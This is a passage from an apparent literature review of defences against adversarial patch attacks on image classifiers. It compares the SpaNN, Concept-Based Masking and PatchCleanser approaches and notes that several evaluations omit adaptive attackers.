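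Much recent work instead adds defenses around the classifier. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* that adversarial training depends on assumptions about the attacker's methods, which leaves it open to unseen and adaptive attacks. Their system moves the camera to collect more views before making a prediction. In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) detect patches from clusters of strong activations in the network's first layer, although detecting a patch doesn't provide the correct label. They report at least 96.6% detection accuracy on image classification for any number of patches, and their tests include an adaptive attacker.

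Other recent evaluations still omit adaptive attacks. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) blurs the parts of an image that most strongly activate the features a ResNet-50 relies on. On ImageNette, this defence recovered the right answer on 96.0% of the images that a 2% patch had made the undefended network misclassify, compared with 91.2% for PatchCleanser. The paper leaves attacks on the defence itself to future work, so the 96.0% should be compared with Vax-a-Net's results against patches made using the original network. An attacker who shaped the patch to avoid the features the defence relies on to find it might do much better, whereas PatchCleanser's certificates would still hold.
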